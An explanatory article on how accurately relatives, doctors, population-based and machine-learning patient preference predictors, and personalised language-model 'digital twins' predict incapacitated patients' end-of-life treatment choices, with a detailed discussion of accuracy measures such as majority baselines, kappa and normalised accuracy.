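# How Accurately Can AI Models Predict One Person's Judgments?

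## What counts as predicting a person's judgment, and how is accuracy measured?

Doctors often have to treat patients who cannot say what they want. For example, a 70-year-old woman is unconscious after a severe stroke and her kidneys have failed. Her doctors must decide today whether to start dialysis. She will die within days without it, but with it she may live for months, probably unable to speak or recognise anyone. Some people in her position would want the treatment and others would refuse it. She left nothing in writing, so the doctors ask her daughter what her mother would have chosen.

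The woman is an incapacitated patient, someone who cannot understand, weigh or communicate a decision about treatment. An advance directive would have helped. This is a document in which a person, before losing capacity, states treatment wishes or names someone to decide. Most people never write one, and according to Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, existing directives often fail to address the situation the patient ends up in. The daughter is therefore acting as a surrogate, a person (usually a relative) who makes treatment decisions for a patient who cannot. Under the standard of substituted judgment, she should choose as her mother would have chosen, while under the best-interests standard she should choose what is best for her mother overall. She may well think that dialysis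 would be good for her mother but that her mother would have refused it. Even so, a good prediction of her mother's choice is useful under both standards, because what a person wanted is usually strong evidence of what is good for them.

Bioethicists have proposed computer models that would do part of the daughter's task. A population predictor (PPP or P3, for "patient preference predictor") infers a patient's choice from the choices of similar people. A clinician would enter the woman's diagnosis, age, sex and perhaps religion, and the program would estimate how likely such a person is to want dialysis. A personalized predictor (P4) uses data about the patient herself. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who proposed the P4, describe it in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) as a large language model further trained on material that the patient produced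 or that describes her.

Outside medicine, the usual term is *digital twin*, meaning a language model that receives one person's data and answers new questions as that person. *AI proxy* is a still broader term for any model that stands in for one person's judgment, including software that acts for someone who is awake and able to answer. The person's record is the data developers use to build such a model. No record is complete, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every digital twin as a "lossy representation" of the person it models.

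It is not obvious what these predictors should predict. Substituted judgment calls for the decision the patient would have made had she been competent. *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* (Johansson and Broström, 2011) discusses the objection that such counterfactual reasoning is flawed. In the dialysis case, for example, if the woman could weigh the decision today, she would not be in the condition that the decision is about. Earp and colleagues instead aim to predict the preferences and values the patient actually held when she was last autonomous.

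Predicting a person's choice is also different from making it for them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and on their partner's behalf, and to predict what their partner would choose. Only the prediction can be scored against the partner's own answer, because a surrogate deciding on a partner's behalf may knowingly choose something other than what they predict, out of love or doubt.

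### Testing predictors on people who can still answer

Researchers can't ask the unconscious woman what she would want, so they test people who can still make their own decisions. Each participant reads hypothetical scenarios and says which treatments they would want. The participant's surrogate reads the same scenarios separately and guesses the answers, and the researchers count the matches. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reproduces one scenario, in which a major stroke has left the participant in a coma and on a breathing machine. After a few months, recovery looks unlikely, and the participant must say whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops. The paper draws on a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 surrogate–patient pairs and 19,526 paired answers, in which the surrogates'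 guesses matched the patients' answers about 68% of the time. Researchers can give a model the same test, using the record in place of a surrogate's lifelong knowledge of the patient.

Predictions for real patients can almost never be checked this way. The patient may have left no record of their view and can no longer give it. If the doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, the prediction can never be checked. If the patient recovers, the answer they give afterwards may differ from the one they would have given before, since serious illness can change what a person wants. Earp and colleagues list these obstacles and point out that they apply as much to relatives' predictions as to software's. They propose comparing all methods on hypothetical scenarios and, where possible, also studying people close to losing capacity. Researchers would predict from data that predate the loss, then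 compare the predictions with what the patient said shortly before it and, in some cases, after recovery. That design is closer to real clinical decisions, but it covers only patients whom somebody interviewed in time.

Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that hypothetical scenarios may overstate surrogates' accuracy, because a relative in a real case has to absorb the medical facts while under stress and in grief. A model doesn't have that problem, but its predictions, like the relative's, are scored against the answers of people imagining a state they have never been in. For *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), a study of urgent stroke decisions, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues interviewed 200 emergency-department patients who had not come in with a stroke. The patients' average age was 46, well below that of typical stroke patients.

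Measured accuracy also depends on the design of the test. A systematic review summarised in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found higher accuracy when scenarios were more extreme, when choices were forced, and when instructions explicitly called for substituted judgment. Bryant and colleagues offered no "undecided" option, arguing that there would be none in a real stroke. Other researchers let surrogates say they were unsure, then scored that answer as a prediction that the patient would want treatment, since doctors treat by default. Johansson and Broström, in *Turning failures into successes*, found this practice in a significant number of studies and call it a confusion. They are right, because whenever the patient did want treatment, a surrogate who made no prediction is scored as correct.

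The choice of scenarios can affect measured accuracy more than any of these factors. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which surrogates' accuracy ranged from 17% on one scenario to 97% on another.

### Agreement and the majority baseline

The simplest score is agreement, the share of questions on which the prediction matches the person's answer. Agreement can be high because the predictor captures how that person differs from others, or only because nearly everyone gives the same answers.

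In one scenario in the stroke study, surrogates predicted whether each of 200 patients would choose a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. They were right for 192 patients, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. That 97.5% is the majority baseline, which is the agreement reached by giving everyone the most common answer. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

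Many surrogate studies report Cohen's kappa beside agreement to allow for this. Kappa subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance, given how often each says yes, and divides the result by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Chance agreement here is 95.1%, so kappa is (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1), or about 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bryant and colleagues think kappa underrates the surrogates, because it drops whenever almost everyone gives the same answer, and they prefer a different coefficient, which is 0.96 here. Both coefficients are fair descriptions of the same 200 pairs. Following the surrogates would seldom have led to the wrong treatment, but their knowledge of the individual patient added nothing to what a doctor could have guessed from the majority. Five refusals are also too few to measure that knowledge well.

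A majority baseline calculated from the participants' own answers is scored against the same answers used to create it. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 adults 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Random guessing would have matched 35% of the answers, and always choosing the sample's most common answer to each question would have matched 59.3%. Using the most common answers from the public 2022 survey instead matched 56.3%, on the 132 questions available for that comparison.

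"Accuracy" can mean closeness rather than exact agreement. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines it as 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833 on this measure but 0 on exact agreement. Random answers also score much higher on the distance measure. Two people who each pick at random on that scale will agree 14% of the time, but their average score on the distance measure is about 62%.

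### Retest agreement and normalised accuracy

People do not always give the same answer twice. Retest agreement is the share of questions that a person answers the same way when asked again later. In the study by Park and colleagues, it was 79.5% after two weeks. It seems unfair to penalise a model for missing answers that the person would not have repeated, so many researchers report normalised accuracy, which is the model's agreement with the person divided by the person's retest agreement. A normalised accuracy of 100% means that the model matches the person's first answers as often as the person's own second answers do. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which presents a dataset for building digital twins of about 2,000 people, reports 71.72% accuracy for the twins and 81.72% retest agreement, which gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85%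 often quoted for interview-based twins is also a normalised figure.

Dividing accuracy by retest agreement raises every predictor's score, including that of a predictor with no information about the individual. Suppose 70 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment, a model's predictions match the choices of 72 of the 100, and retest agreement is 80%. The division raises the model's score from 72% to 90%, but it also raises the score for predicting that every patient would refuse from 70% to 87.5%.

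| Predictor | Agreement | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse" for everyone | 70% | 87.5% | 0% |
| The model | 72% | 90% | 20% |
| The patients' own second answers | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between the majority baseline and retest agreement a predictor closes. For the model this is (72 − 70) / (80 − 70), or 20%. The model's normalised accuracy is 90%, even though it gets only two more patients in a hundred right than a rule that ignores who the patient is. In a similar case with real data, Park and colleagues gave a model only each participant's demographic details. Its agreement was 60.4%, about one point above the majority baseline, but its normalised accuracy was 0.77.

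Agreement also counts all errors equally. The model in the example could reach 72 by identifying 4 of the 30 patients who want the treatment while misjudging 2 of the 70 who would refuse it, or by identifying 10 and misjudging 8. Doctors who followed the second version would treat six more patients who want treatment and six more who do not. Which version is better depends on whether it is worse to treat someone against their wishes or to let someone die who wanted to live, and no accuracy score measures that.

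### Why a model can beat the retest

A model can score higher than a person's retest agreement, because a retest compares two noisy answers, while the model's prediction adds no noise of its own. For example, a man with a settled preference against dialysis might give the wrong answer 10% of the time because he misreads the question or ticks the wrong box. If these errors are independent, he agrees with himself 82% of the time, either because both answers are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or because both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). A model that always predicts his settled preference would match any one of his answers 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy would be about 110% (0.90 / 0.82).

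How far a model can score above the retest figure depends on why people contradict themselves. If the 100 patients with 80% retest agreement all have settled preferences and slip at the same rate, a model that knew every preference would score about 89%. If instead 60 of them never waver and the other 40 have no view and toss a coin each time, retest agreement is still 80%. In that case no model can be expected to score above 80%, because the 40 have no preferences to predict. The true ceiling lies between these figures, so the model in the table has covered between 11% and 20% of the distance to it.

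The same point applies to correlations. In classical test theory, the correlation between an observed score and the true score behind it equals the square root of the test's reliability, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) explains. If the reliability is 0.64, a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of 0.80. Researchers often mistake the reliability itself for the limit, an error that *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes in the evaluation of brain models. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model exceeded the correlation between two human samples. The researchers split their survey respondents into random halves and, for each half, ranked the questions on a measure related to ideology. The two halves' rankings correlated at 0.35 on average, while a model's predicted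 ranking correlated with a half-sample at 0.47. That result concerns groups of respondents, but the arithmetic is the same for one person.

All of this assumes that the person's underlying view did not change between the two rounds. Some people answer differently because they have changed their minds, and this happens more often when the wait is longer. On 108 of the 131 questions that allowed a comparison, participants in the study by Park and colleagues were more consistent over two weeks than an earlier analysis of survey waves two years apart would suggest. A model's normalised accuracy can therefore rise just because the researchers waited longer before asking again. Participants who remember their first answers and repeat them will look more consistent than they are, which lowers the model's normalised accuracy.

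### Correlation across people and across questions

For ratings and sums of money, where requiring an exact match would be too strict, researchers often report the correlation between predicted and actual answers. It is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. A correlation across people on one question measures whether the participants with higher predicted ratings actually give higher ratings. A correlation across questions for one person measures whether the model predicts higher ratings on the questions that person rated higher. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, call the first the item-level correlation and the second the profile correlation.

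A model can have a high profile correlation without being able to tell one person from another. Suppose most patients are keen on antibiotics, lukewarm about dialysis and strongly against months on a ventilator. A model that predicts this pattern for everybody will have a high profile correlation with most of them. It will not help the doctors of the woman in the stroke ward. They can find out what most patients want, but they need to know whether she is an exception.

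The choice between the two measures can reverse a ranking. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games for real money, deciding how much to give to, or share with, other players. Simulations built from interviews had an average profile correlation of 0.48 with the participants' choices, and simulations built from demographics alone did better, at 0.56. Within each game, across people, the interview simulations did better, at 0.11 compared with 0.04. The participants' own retest correlations were 0.90 on the profile measure and 0.44 within games. Park and colleagues explain that the profile correlation depends mostly on predicting which games draw out larger amounts, which a model can do without any information about the player.

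Zhang and Ma found the same split in digital twins of survey respondents. Averaged over 17 tasks, the twins' accuracy was between 68% and 72%, depending on the language model, and their profile correlations were medium to large. But most item-level correlations were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than the random baseline.

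## How well do relatives and doctors predict a patient's choices?

The 68% figure for relatives comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: a systematic review* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), which covered 151 hypothetical scenarios. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those who were simply the next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy either. According to the review, these results undermine a common justification for relying on relatives, that they can predict what the patient would want.

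In *Substituted judgment* (1991), one of the best-known early studies, Seckler and colleagues asked chronically ill elderly patients whether they would want to be resuscitated, first in their current health and then with progressive dementia. Agreement between the patients' answers and those of their close relatives and primary care doctors ranged from 59% to 88%. Most patients wanted resuscitation in both scenarios, so relatives and doctors could have reached much of that agreement by saying yes for everyone. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, never rose above 0.3. Still, 87% of patients thought their family would represent their wishes accurately, and 90% thought their doctor would. Only 16% had ever discussed resuscitation with their family, and 7% with their doctor.

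Asking doctors instead of relatives would probably not improve the predictions. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2006 review as evidence that relatives, despite their errors, may predict better than doctors.

Accuracy varies with the scenario in larger studies too. In 1998, Sulmasy and colleagues tested 300 pairs and found 66% agreement overall, with a range of 37% to 73% across scenarios, according to *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*. Surrogates seem to do best on questions about the patient's current health, where they are least needed because the patient can still answer. The review also lists a 2000 study in which agreement reached 99% for treatment in current health, and a 2016 study in which it averaged 51% for current health, 36% for severe stroke and coma, and 30% for cancer.

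No newer meta-analysis appears to have replaced the 68%. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) did not pool its studies, but it reported a median accuracy of 71%, with about half the studies between 64% and 75%. This only weakly confirms the earlier figure, because the two reviews share some older studies and the newer one mixes treatment choices with broader values. Meier and colleagues still use the 2006 error rate of 32% as their reference, and note that many of the key studies are more than a decade old. So 68% remains the best single figure for relatives in general. It is a poor benchmark for any particular model, because a model tested on easy scenarios could exceed it without being more accurate than relatives would have been on the same questions.

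*Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (Moorman, Hauser and Carr, 2007) is a much larger study, using data from 2,750 married couples in a long-running Wisconsin survey, nearly all of them white and in their mid-60s. One partner predicted whether the other would want to continue or stop all life-prolonging treatment in a serious illness with very low chances of survival. The predictions were wrong 13% of the time when the illness impaired speech, walking or recognition of others, and 26% of the time when it caused severe, constant pain. These error rates imply accuracy of 87% and 74%, but they leave out everyone who answered "I don't know". A 2008 analysis of the same number of couples from the survey counted the uncertain answers and found accuracy of 62% to 77%.

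### Projection

The best-documented reason for surrogates' errors is projection, which means attributing one's own wishes to the patient. Moorman and colleagues cite three studies in which surrogates' own preferences explained more of the variation in their predictions than the patients' preferences did. One of the three, *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (Fagerlin and colleagues, 2001), tested 60 students paired with a parent and 361 outpatients paired with their surrogates.

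Moorman and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. People who are close tend to assume that they want the same things, and a long marriage can make them overconfident about it. People also find it hard to imagine wanting something different from what they want now. A healthy husband trying to predict what his wife would want in constant pain may start by asking what he would want himself. He may get that wrong because he is not in pain, and then adjust the wrong answer for the differences between them.

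Measuring projection is difficult because couples often want the same things. Suppose a husband knows nothing about his wife's wishes and always gives his own answer. If they agree on 70% of the questions, he will score 70%, slightly above the average in the 2006 review. That score would look like knowledge of her wishes, but he would be wrong on every question where they disagree.

To deal with this, Moorman and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the influence of the spouse's actual preference on each prediction from that of the predictor's own. The predictor's own preference mattered even after the model accounted for the spouse's. The pattern was similar for husbands and wives, whether or not the couple had discussed the subject, and whether or not the spouse was seriously ill.

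Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked only at the wrong predictions that surrogates made about seriously ill hospital patients. In 144 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogate was wrong about whether the patient wanted resuscitation, and 62.5% of those predictions matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient. In 294 pairs, the surrogate was wrong about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain, and 88.4% of those predictions matched the surrogate's own preference for the patient. Because each question had only two options, about half of the predictions might have matched even if the surrogates' wishes had no effect on them. The first figure is therefore modest evidence that surrogates project their wishes onto patients, and the second is much stronger evidence. The influence could also run the other way, since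 a son who wrongly believes that his father wants resuscitation may want it for him for that reason.

An experiment with invented patients avoids that problem. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) asked 1,445 American adults whether the spouses of unconscious 85-year-olds in hospital should choose life-extending treatment or comfort care for them. The researchers randomly varied what, if anything, the patient had written in an advance directive, and asked respondents what they would want for themselves. The table gives the share who chose life-extending treatment for a patient with dementia.

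| Patient's wishes | Respondents who wanted only comfort care for themselves | Respondents who wanted life-extending treatment even if they could not live independently afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown or unsure | 11% | 51% |
| Directive asks for life-extending treatment | 66% | 84% |
| Directive asks for comfort care | 5% | 16% |

When nobody knew the patient's wishes, the gap between the two groups was 40 percentage points. A clear directive cut it to 18 or 11 points. Respondents were asked what the spouse should do, not what the patient would choose. The experiment therefore shows that people's own wishes influence their decisions for others, but not that they mispredict what others would choose.

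Respondents were also less likely to follow a directive asking for life-extending treatment when the patient had dementia. They followed it 73% of the time, compared with 92% when the patient was physically disabled but mentally well. In October 2026 Nicholas and colleagues published a larger survey, of nearly 6,000 people. According to *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026), 21.5% of respondents endorsed life-sustaining treatment for a patient with dementia, compared with 39.8% for a patient with normal cognition. Even when a directive requested treatment, dementia lowered support by 18.6 percentage points. Respondents who would want such treatment themselves were again more likely to recommend it. The scenarios did not state how severe the dementia was or how likely the patient was to survive, so some respondents may have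 pictured the patient with dementia as sicker.

Some departures from the patient's wishes are deliberate. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Batteux and colleagues suggest in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) that other departures may come from different attitudes to risk. A wife might know that her husband would accept a ventilator only if he had a decent chance of recovery, but still predict his choice wrongly because she considers 20% a decent chance and he doesn't.

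### Do discussion and training help?

Some studies have found that surrogates predict better when they have talked to the patient. In the 1998 study by Sulmasy and colleagues, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken in detail with the surrogate about end-of-life care. For a surrogate who would otherwise be right 60% of the time, that would mean being right about 74% of the time. But pairs who talk in detail may differ from other pairs in many ways, and the 2006 review found no such benefit across the studies it covered.

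Randomised trials can separate the effect of discussing preferences from differences between people who do and don't discuss them. Moorman and colleagues report that in one such trial, *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001), surrogates who discussed the patient's preferences as part of the study predicted no better than surrogates in a control group. The 2008 analysis of Wisconsin couples may help explain why. Surrogates were less often uncertain when their spouses had discussed their preferences with someone, but no type or amount of planning made errors less likely. Discussion may therefore make some surrogates more confident but no more accurate.

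It is also hard to know what a "prior discussion" was. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 2017 study of 350 patient-surrogate pairs who agreed, on average, only 75% of the time about whether they had taken particular steps to plan for future care. If a quarter of such reports conflict, comparing pairs who reportedly talked with pairs who didn't will make any real effect harder to detect. Legal appointment is similarly hard to interpret. Moorman and colleagues point out that some people appoint a surrogate to make sure their wishes are followed, while others would rather not make the decisions themselves.

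Surrogates' confidence only weakly predicts their accuracy. Meier and colleagues studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over, more than 80% of whom believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who said "very well" about medical treatment correctly answered, on average, about half a question more out of three than those who said they knew little. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of surrogates agreed with the patient about the goals of end-of-life care, and agreement had little relation to the surrogates' confidence.

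Experience doesn't necessarily help either. Surrogates in the 1998 study who had experience with life-sustaining treatments had 0.41 times the odds of predicting correctly, which would lower a surrogate's accuracy from 70% to about 49%. Nicholas and colleagues found that respondents who mentioned personal experience of dementia or end-of-life decisions followed a dementia patient's request for life-extending treatment 47% of the time, compared with 74% for other respondents. A plausible explanation is that people who have watched a relative suffer have a vivid picture of what they would want to avoid, and apply it to someone else.

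A few more structured attempts have worked better. Moorman and colleagues mention a successful programme in which a health professional led the discussion shortly before major surgery. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes three others:

- In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss their values with a member of the research team predicted better than surrogates who did not.
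- In a 2009 study, surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia. All eight predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a verbal description. The whole study had 14 pairs.
- In a 2022 study, researchers compared the answers of relatives and staff with preferences that 36 people had stated on video. Agreement was 58% and 66% in the two groups that received the intervention and 43% in the control group.

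These programmes may have worked because they gave surrogates something more specific than general encouragement to talk, such as a concrete picture of the illness or the patient's own explanation of what mattered to them. But the studies are too small to overturn the result of the randomised trial.

### What the studies leave out

Spalding (2021), in *Accuracy in Surrogate End-of-Life Medical Decision-Making*, reviewed 25 studies and found general agreement that surrogates predict poorly. She cautions that the quality of the methods varied and that the results may not generalise far. She recommends using standardised scenarios, collecting several kinds of data on the same decision, and paying more attention to how surrogates decide, not only whether their choices match the patient's.

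The American Bar Foundation (2014) published a critique of the whole design of these studies, which it compares to *The Newlywed Game*, a television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers. Such tests assume, among other things, that patients' preferences can be known, that surrogates have accurate information and that circumstances don't change. The critique is a good reason to doubt that the tests show what surrogates do in hospitals, where the facts change daily and several relatives may be involved. It is a weaker objection to using the tests to compare predictors, since a model that can't guess a person's answers under these simple conditions is unlikely to do better in a real emergency.

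In the Swiss study, partners predicted fewer answers correctly than someone who always guessed the most common answer would have. Almost all respondents (94.6%) would have forgone life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated with little hope of recovery. Their partners predicted their answers to this question correctly 81.3% of the time and incorrectly 8.4% of the time, and otherwise said they had no idea. Over all three treatment questions, which also covered resuscitation and reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms, partners averaged 1.9 correct answers, while always guessing the most common answer would have averaged about 2.2. If the "no idea" responses are left out, partners were right about 74% of the time, against 72% for the most common answers.

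So people who had shared a home, often for decades, did hardly better than a rule that used no information about their partner. An earlier American study found much the same with surrogates whom the patients had chosen. In *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) compared predictions by the surrogates of 401 older outpatients with predictions based on the most common choices, and the two were equally accurate.

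## How well can a patient's choice be predicted from other people's choices?

Always guessing the most common answer is crude because it gives every patient the same prediction. A population predictor accounts for differences between kinds of patient. Researchers build one by surveying many people about their traits (such as age, sex, religion and health) and which treatments they would want in a series of imagined illnesses. They then fit a statistical model that estimates how strongly each trait is associated with each choice. Given a new patient's traits, the model can estimate the probability that she would want a particular treatment.

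A simple way to predict a patient's choice is to multiply odds. Suppose that 60% of men under 75 who don't pray daily want to be resuscitated if their heart stops, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that being 75 or older multiplies the odds by 0.6, being a woman by 0.8, and praying daily by 1.5. For an 80-year-old woman who doesn't pray daily, the odds are 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.72, or a probability of 42%. If she does pray daily, the odds are 1.08 and the probability is 52%. A program that only answered yes or no would predict that she would refuse resuscitation in the first case and accept it in the second, although both probabilities are close to 50%.

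Accuracy scores count only whether each prediction fell on the right side of 50%. A doctor also needs the probabilities to be right, so that about 90% of the patients with a predicted 90% chance of wanting dialysis do want it. This is called calibration, and researchers often neglect it. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict how patients would rate their own health or satisfaction, most often after surgery. Only 24 of the studies checked calibration.

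### The first estimate

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a predictor of this kind, which they called a "population-based treatment indicator". They imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. They argued that if 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, his doctors would have strong evidence that he would refuse them too.

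Nobody had collected such data, so the version they tested was a single rule drawn from American surveys, which used no personal traits. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other data suggested that many Americans want life-saving treatment if it has even a 1% chance of returning them to a state they find acceptable. The indicator therefore predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise.

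Shalowitz and colleagues applied this rule to scenarios from the earlier studies of surrogates, using the published percentages. If the rule predicted refusal in a scenario where 80% of patients had refused, it scored 80%. Overall, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% in the same scenarios. Both figures are well above the usual 68% for surrogates, probably because the comparison left out many of the harder scenarios. For example, it excluded any state of health for which the researchers had no data on whether Americans would find it acceptable.

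The 78.5% is further evidence that surrogates do about as well as a rule that ignores who the patient is, as Smucker and colleagues found in 2000. It does not show that a patient's traits help to predict her choice, because a rule that gives everyone in a scenario the same answer can never beat the majority baseline.

The rule is also partly vague, because many scenarios described the chance of recovery only in words such as "unlikely". Shalowitz and colleagues therefore added that the indicator would predict refusal when the outlook sounded bad and acceptance when it sounded good. The stroke patient whose kidneys have failed, for example, would probably never speak or recognise anyone again. "Probably" implies more than a 1% chance of recovery, so the original rule predicts that she would want dialysis, while the added rule predicts that she would refuse it.

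### Rid and Wendler's proposal

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a full proposal for a patient preference predictor in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), Rid and Wendler started from evidence that treatment preferences vary with age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, education, occupation, religion and where people live. They wanted large surveys to record these traits along with people's health, general values and relevant experiences, such as having watched a relative die. Respondents would also say what they would want in various medical scenarios.

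Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the prediction. Doctors and relatives could treat it as one more thing to discuss. Doctors could also treat it as a weak default, which they follow unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default, which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. Using it as either kind of default requires much better evidence of accuracy than discussing it does, because a tired or uncertain relative may simply accept the default.

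Rid and Wendler thought such a tool would predict an average person's choices at least as accurately as surrogates do. People debated for years whether to use one before anyone tried to build one. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) argues that the barrier to using such models is fundamentally one of design, and that developers need to make them relevant to clinical work.

### The Swiss test

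In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first working patient preference predictor to use machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, a long-running study of people aged 50 and over. The models predicted whether each participant would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped.

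The researchers trained three models for different situations. The first used only demographic data. The second, a clinical model, used information that a hospital would probably have in its electronic records. The third, which they call personalized, added more information about the individual. According to Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode by an AI researcher and an emergency doctor, this included how important it was to people not to be a burden or not to die alone, how often they prayed, and how lonely or extraverted they were.

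The researchers used fivefold cross-validation so that no model was tested on the people it had learned from. They divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models predicted participants' choices better than the participants' own partners did. The podcast's hosts put the partners at around 58%, the demographic model above 60% and the personalized model above 70%, but gave no figure for the clinical model.

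Predicting "yes" for everyone, the majority baseline, would have been right about 63% to 65% of the time, based on two other papers that drew on the same survey. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that 65.2% of adults aged 58 and over wanted resuscitation, and the figure was 63.3% in the study of couples by Meier and colleagues. The best model correctly predicted the wishes of perhaps five to seven more people in every hundred than this baseline, and the demographic model may have added nothing.

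The partners' score also depends on how we count those who said they had no idea. Meier and colleagues found that 27.3% of partners gave the wrong answer about resuscitation. If about 58% were right, the remaining 15% or so must have had no idea, and roughly 68% of the partners who gave an answer were right. The samples differ slightly, so the estimates in this table are approximate.

| Predictor of the resuscitation choice | Correct |
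|---|---|
| Partners, counting "no idea" as wrong | about 58% |
| "Yes" for everyone | about 63–65% |
| Partners who gave an answer | about 68% |
| Best model | 70.6% |

The model has an advantage over a partner who doesn't know what the patient would choose, because it always gives a prediction. But a doctor could get much of the same benefit by assuming "yes" whenever the partner doesn't know. If that guess were right as often for these patients as for everyone else, partners and doctors together would be right about 67% of the time, and the model's lead would shrink from twelve or thirteen percentage points to three or four.

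Even the personalized model learns from other people's choices. If people who pray daily and dread being a burden tend to refuse resuscitation, for instance, the model might predict that a new patient with the same traits would refuse it too. Two patients who gave identical survey answers would get identical predictions, whatever their reasons or histories. The model also requires survey answers that hospitals rarely have. A patient who completed a questionnaire about their values could also have been asked directly about resuscitation, so a model like this would be most useful for treatments that nobody thought to ask about.

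The extra information may matter less than one would expect. The podcast's hosts report that demographic facts such as age and sex were the strongest predictors, ahead of both medical history and values. Balch and colleagues found the opposite in the studies they reviewed, where patients' ratings of their own health before treatment usually predicted their later ratings best and demographic facts seldom ranked near the top. They suggest building a preference predictor on such ratings, reasoning that someone who would be satisfied with life after a treatment would choose to have it. That doesn't follow, because a person may refuse a treatment to avoid a disability that they would have adapted to. It would also be unwise to apply the review's finding to the Swiss models, because predicting knee pain from earlier knee pain is very different from predicting whether someone wants to be revived.

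### What the participants were choosing

The survey question was about resuscitation in the participant's current state of health, not in a coma, after a severe stroke or in any other condition that would make survival less attractive. Starke and colleagues therefore tested their models on a simpler decision than many that surrogates face. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues add that the question offered no alternative such as comfort care, so some people may have said yes because refusing sounded like being abandoned.

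Many participants also misunderstood what they were choosing. In Switzerland, fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds who are resuscitated outside hospital survive to be discharged. When the survey asked how likely survival was, only 9.3% of respondents picked the correct range, up to 25%. After adjustment for age, health and other traits, respondents who answered correctly were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation.

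A model trained on these answers will reproduce the misunderstanding. If a woman said yes because she believed that most people survive, a prediction of "yes" counts as correct, even though she might choose differently after a doctor explained the odds. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving participants the survival figures before asking what they want, but the model's predictions might then differ from what patients had told their families.

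### Are group statistics the wrong kind of evidence?

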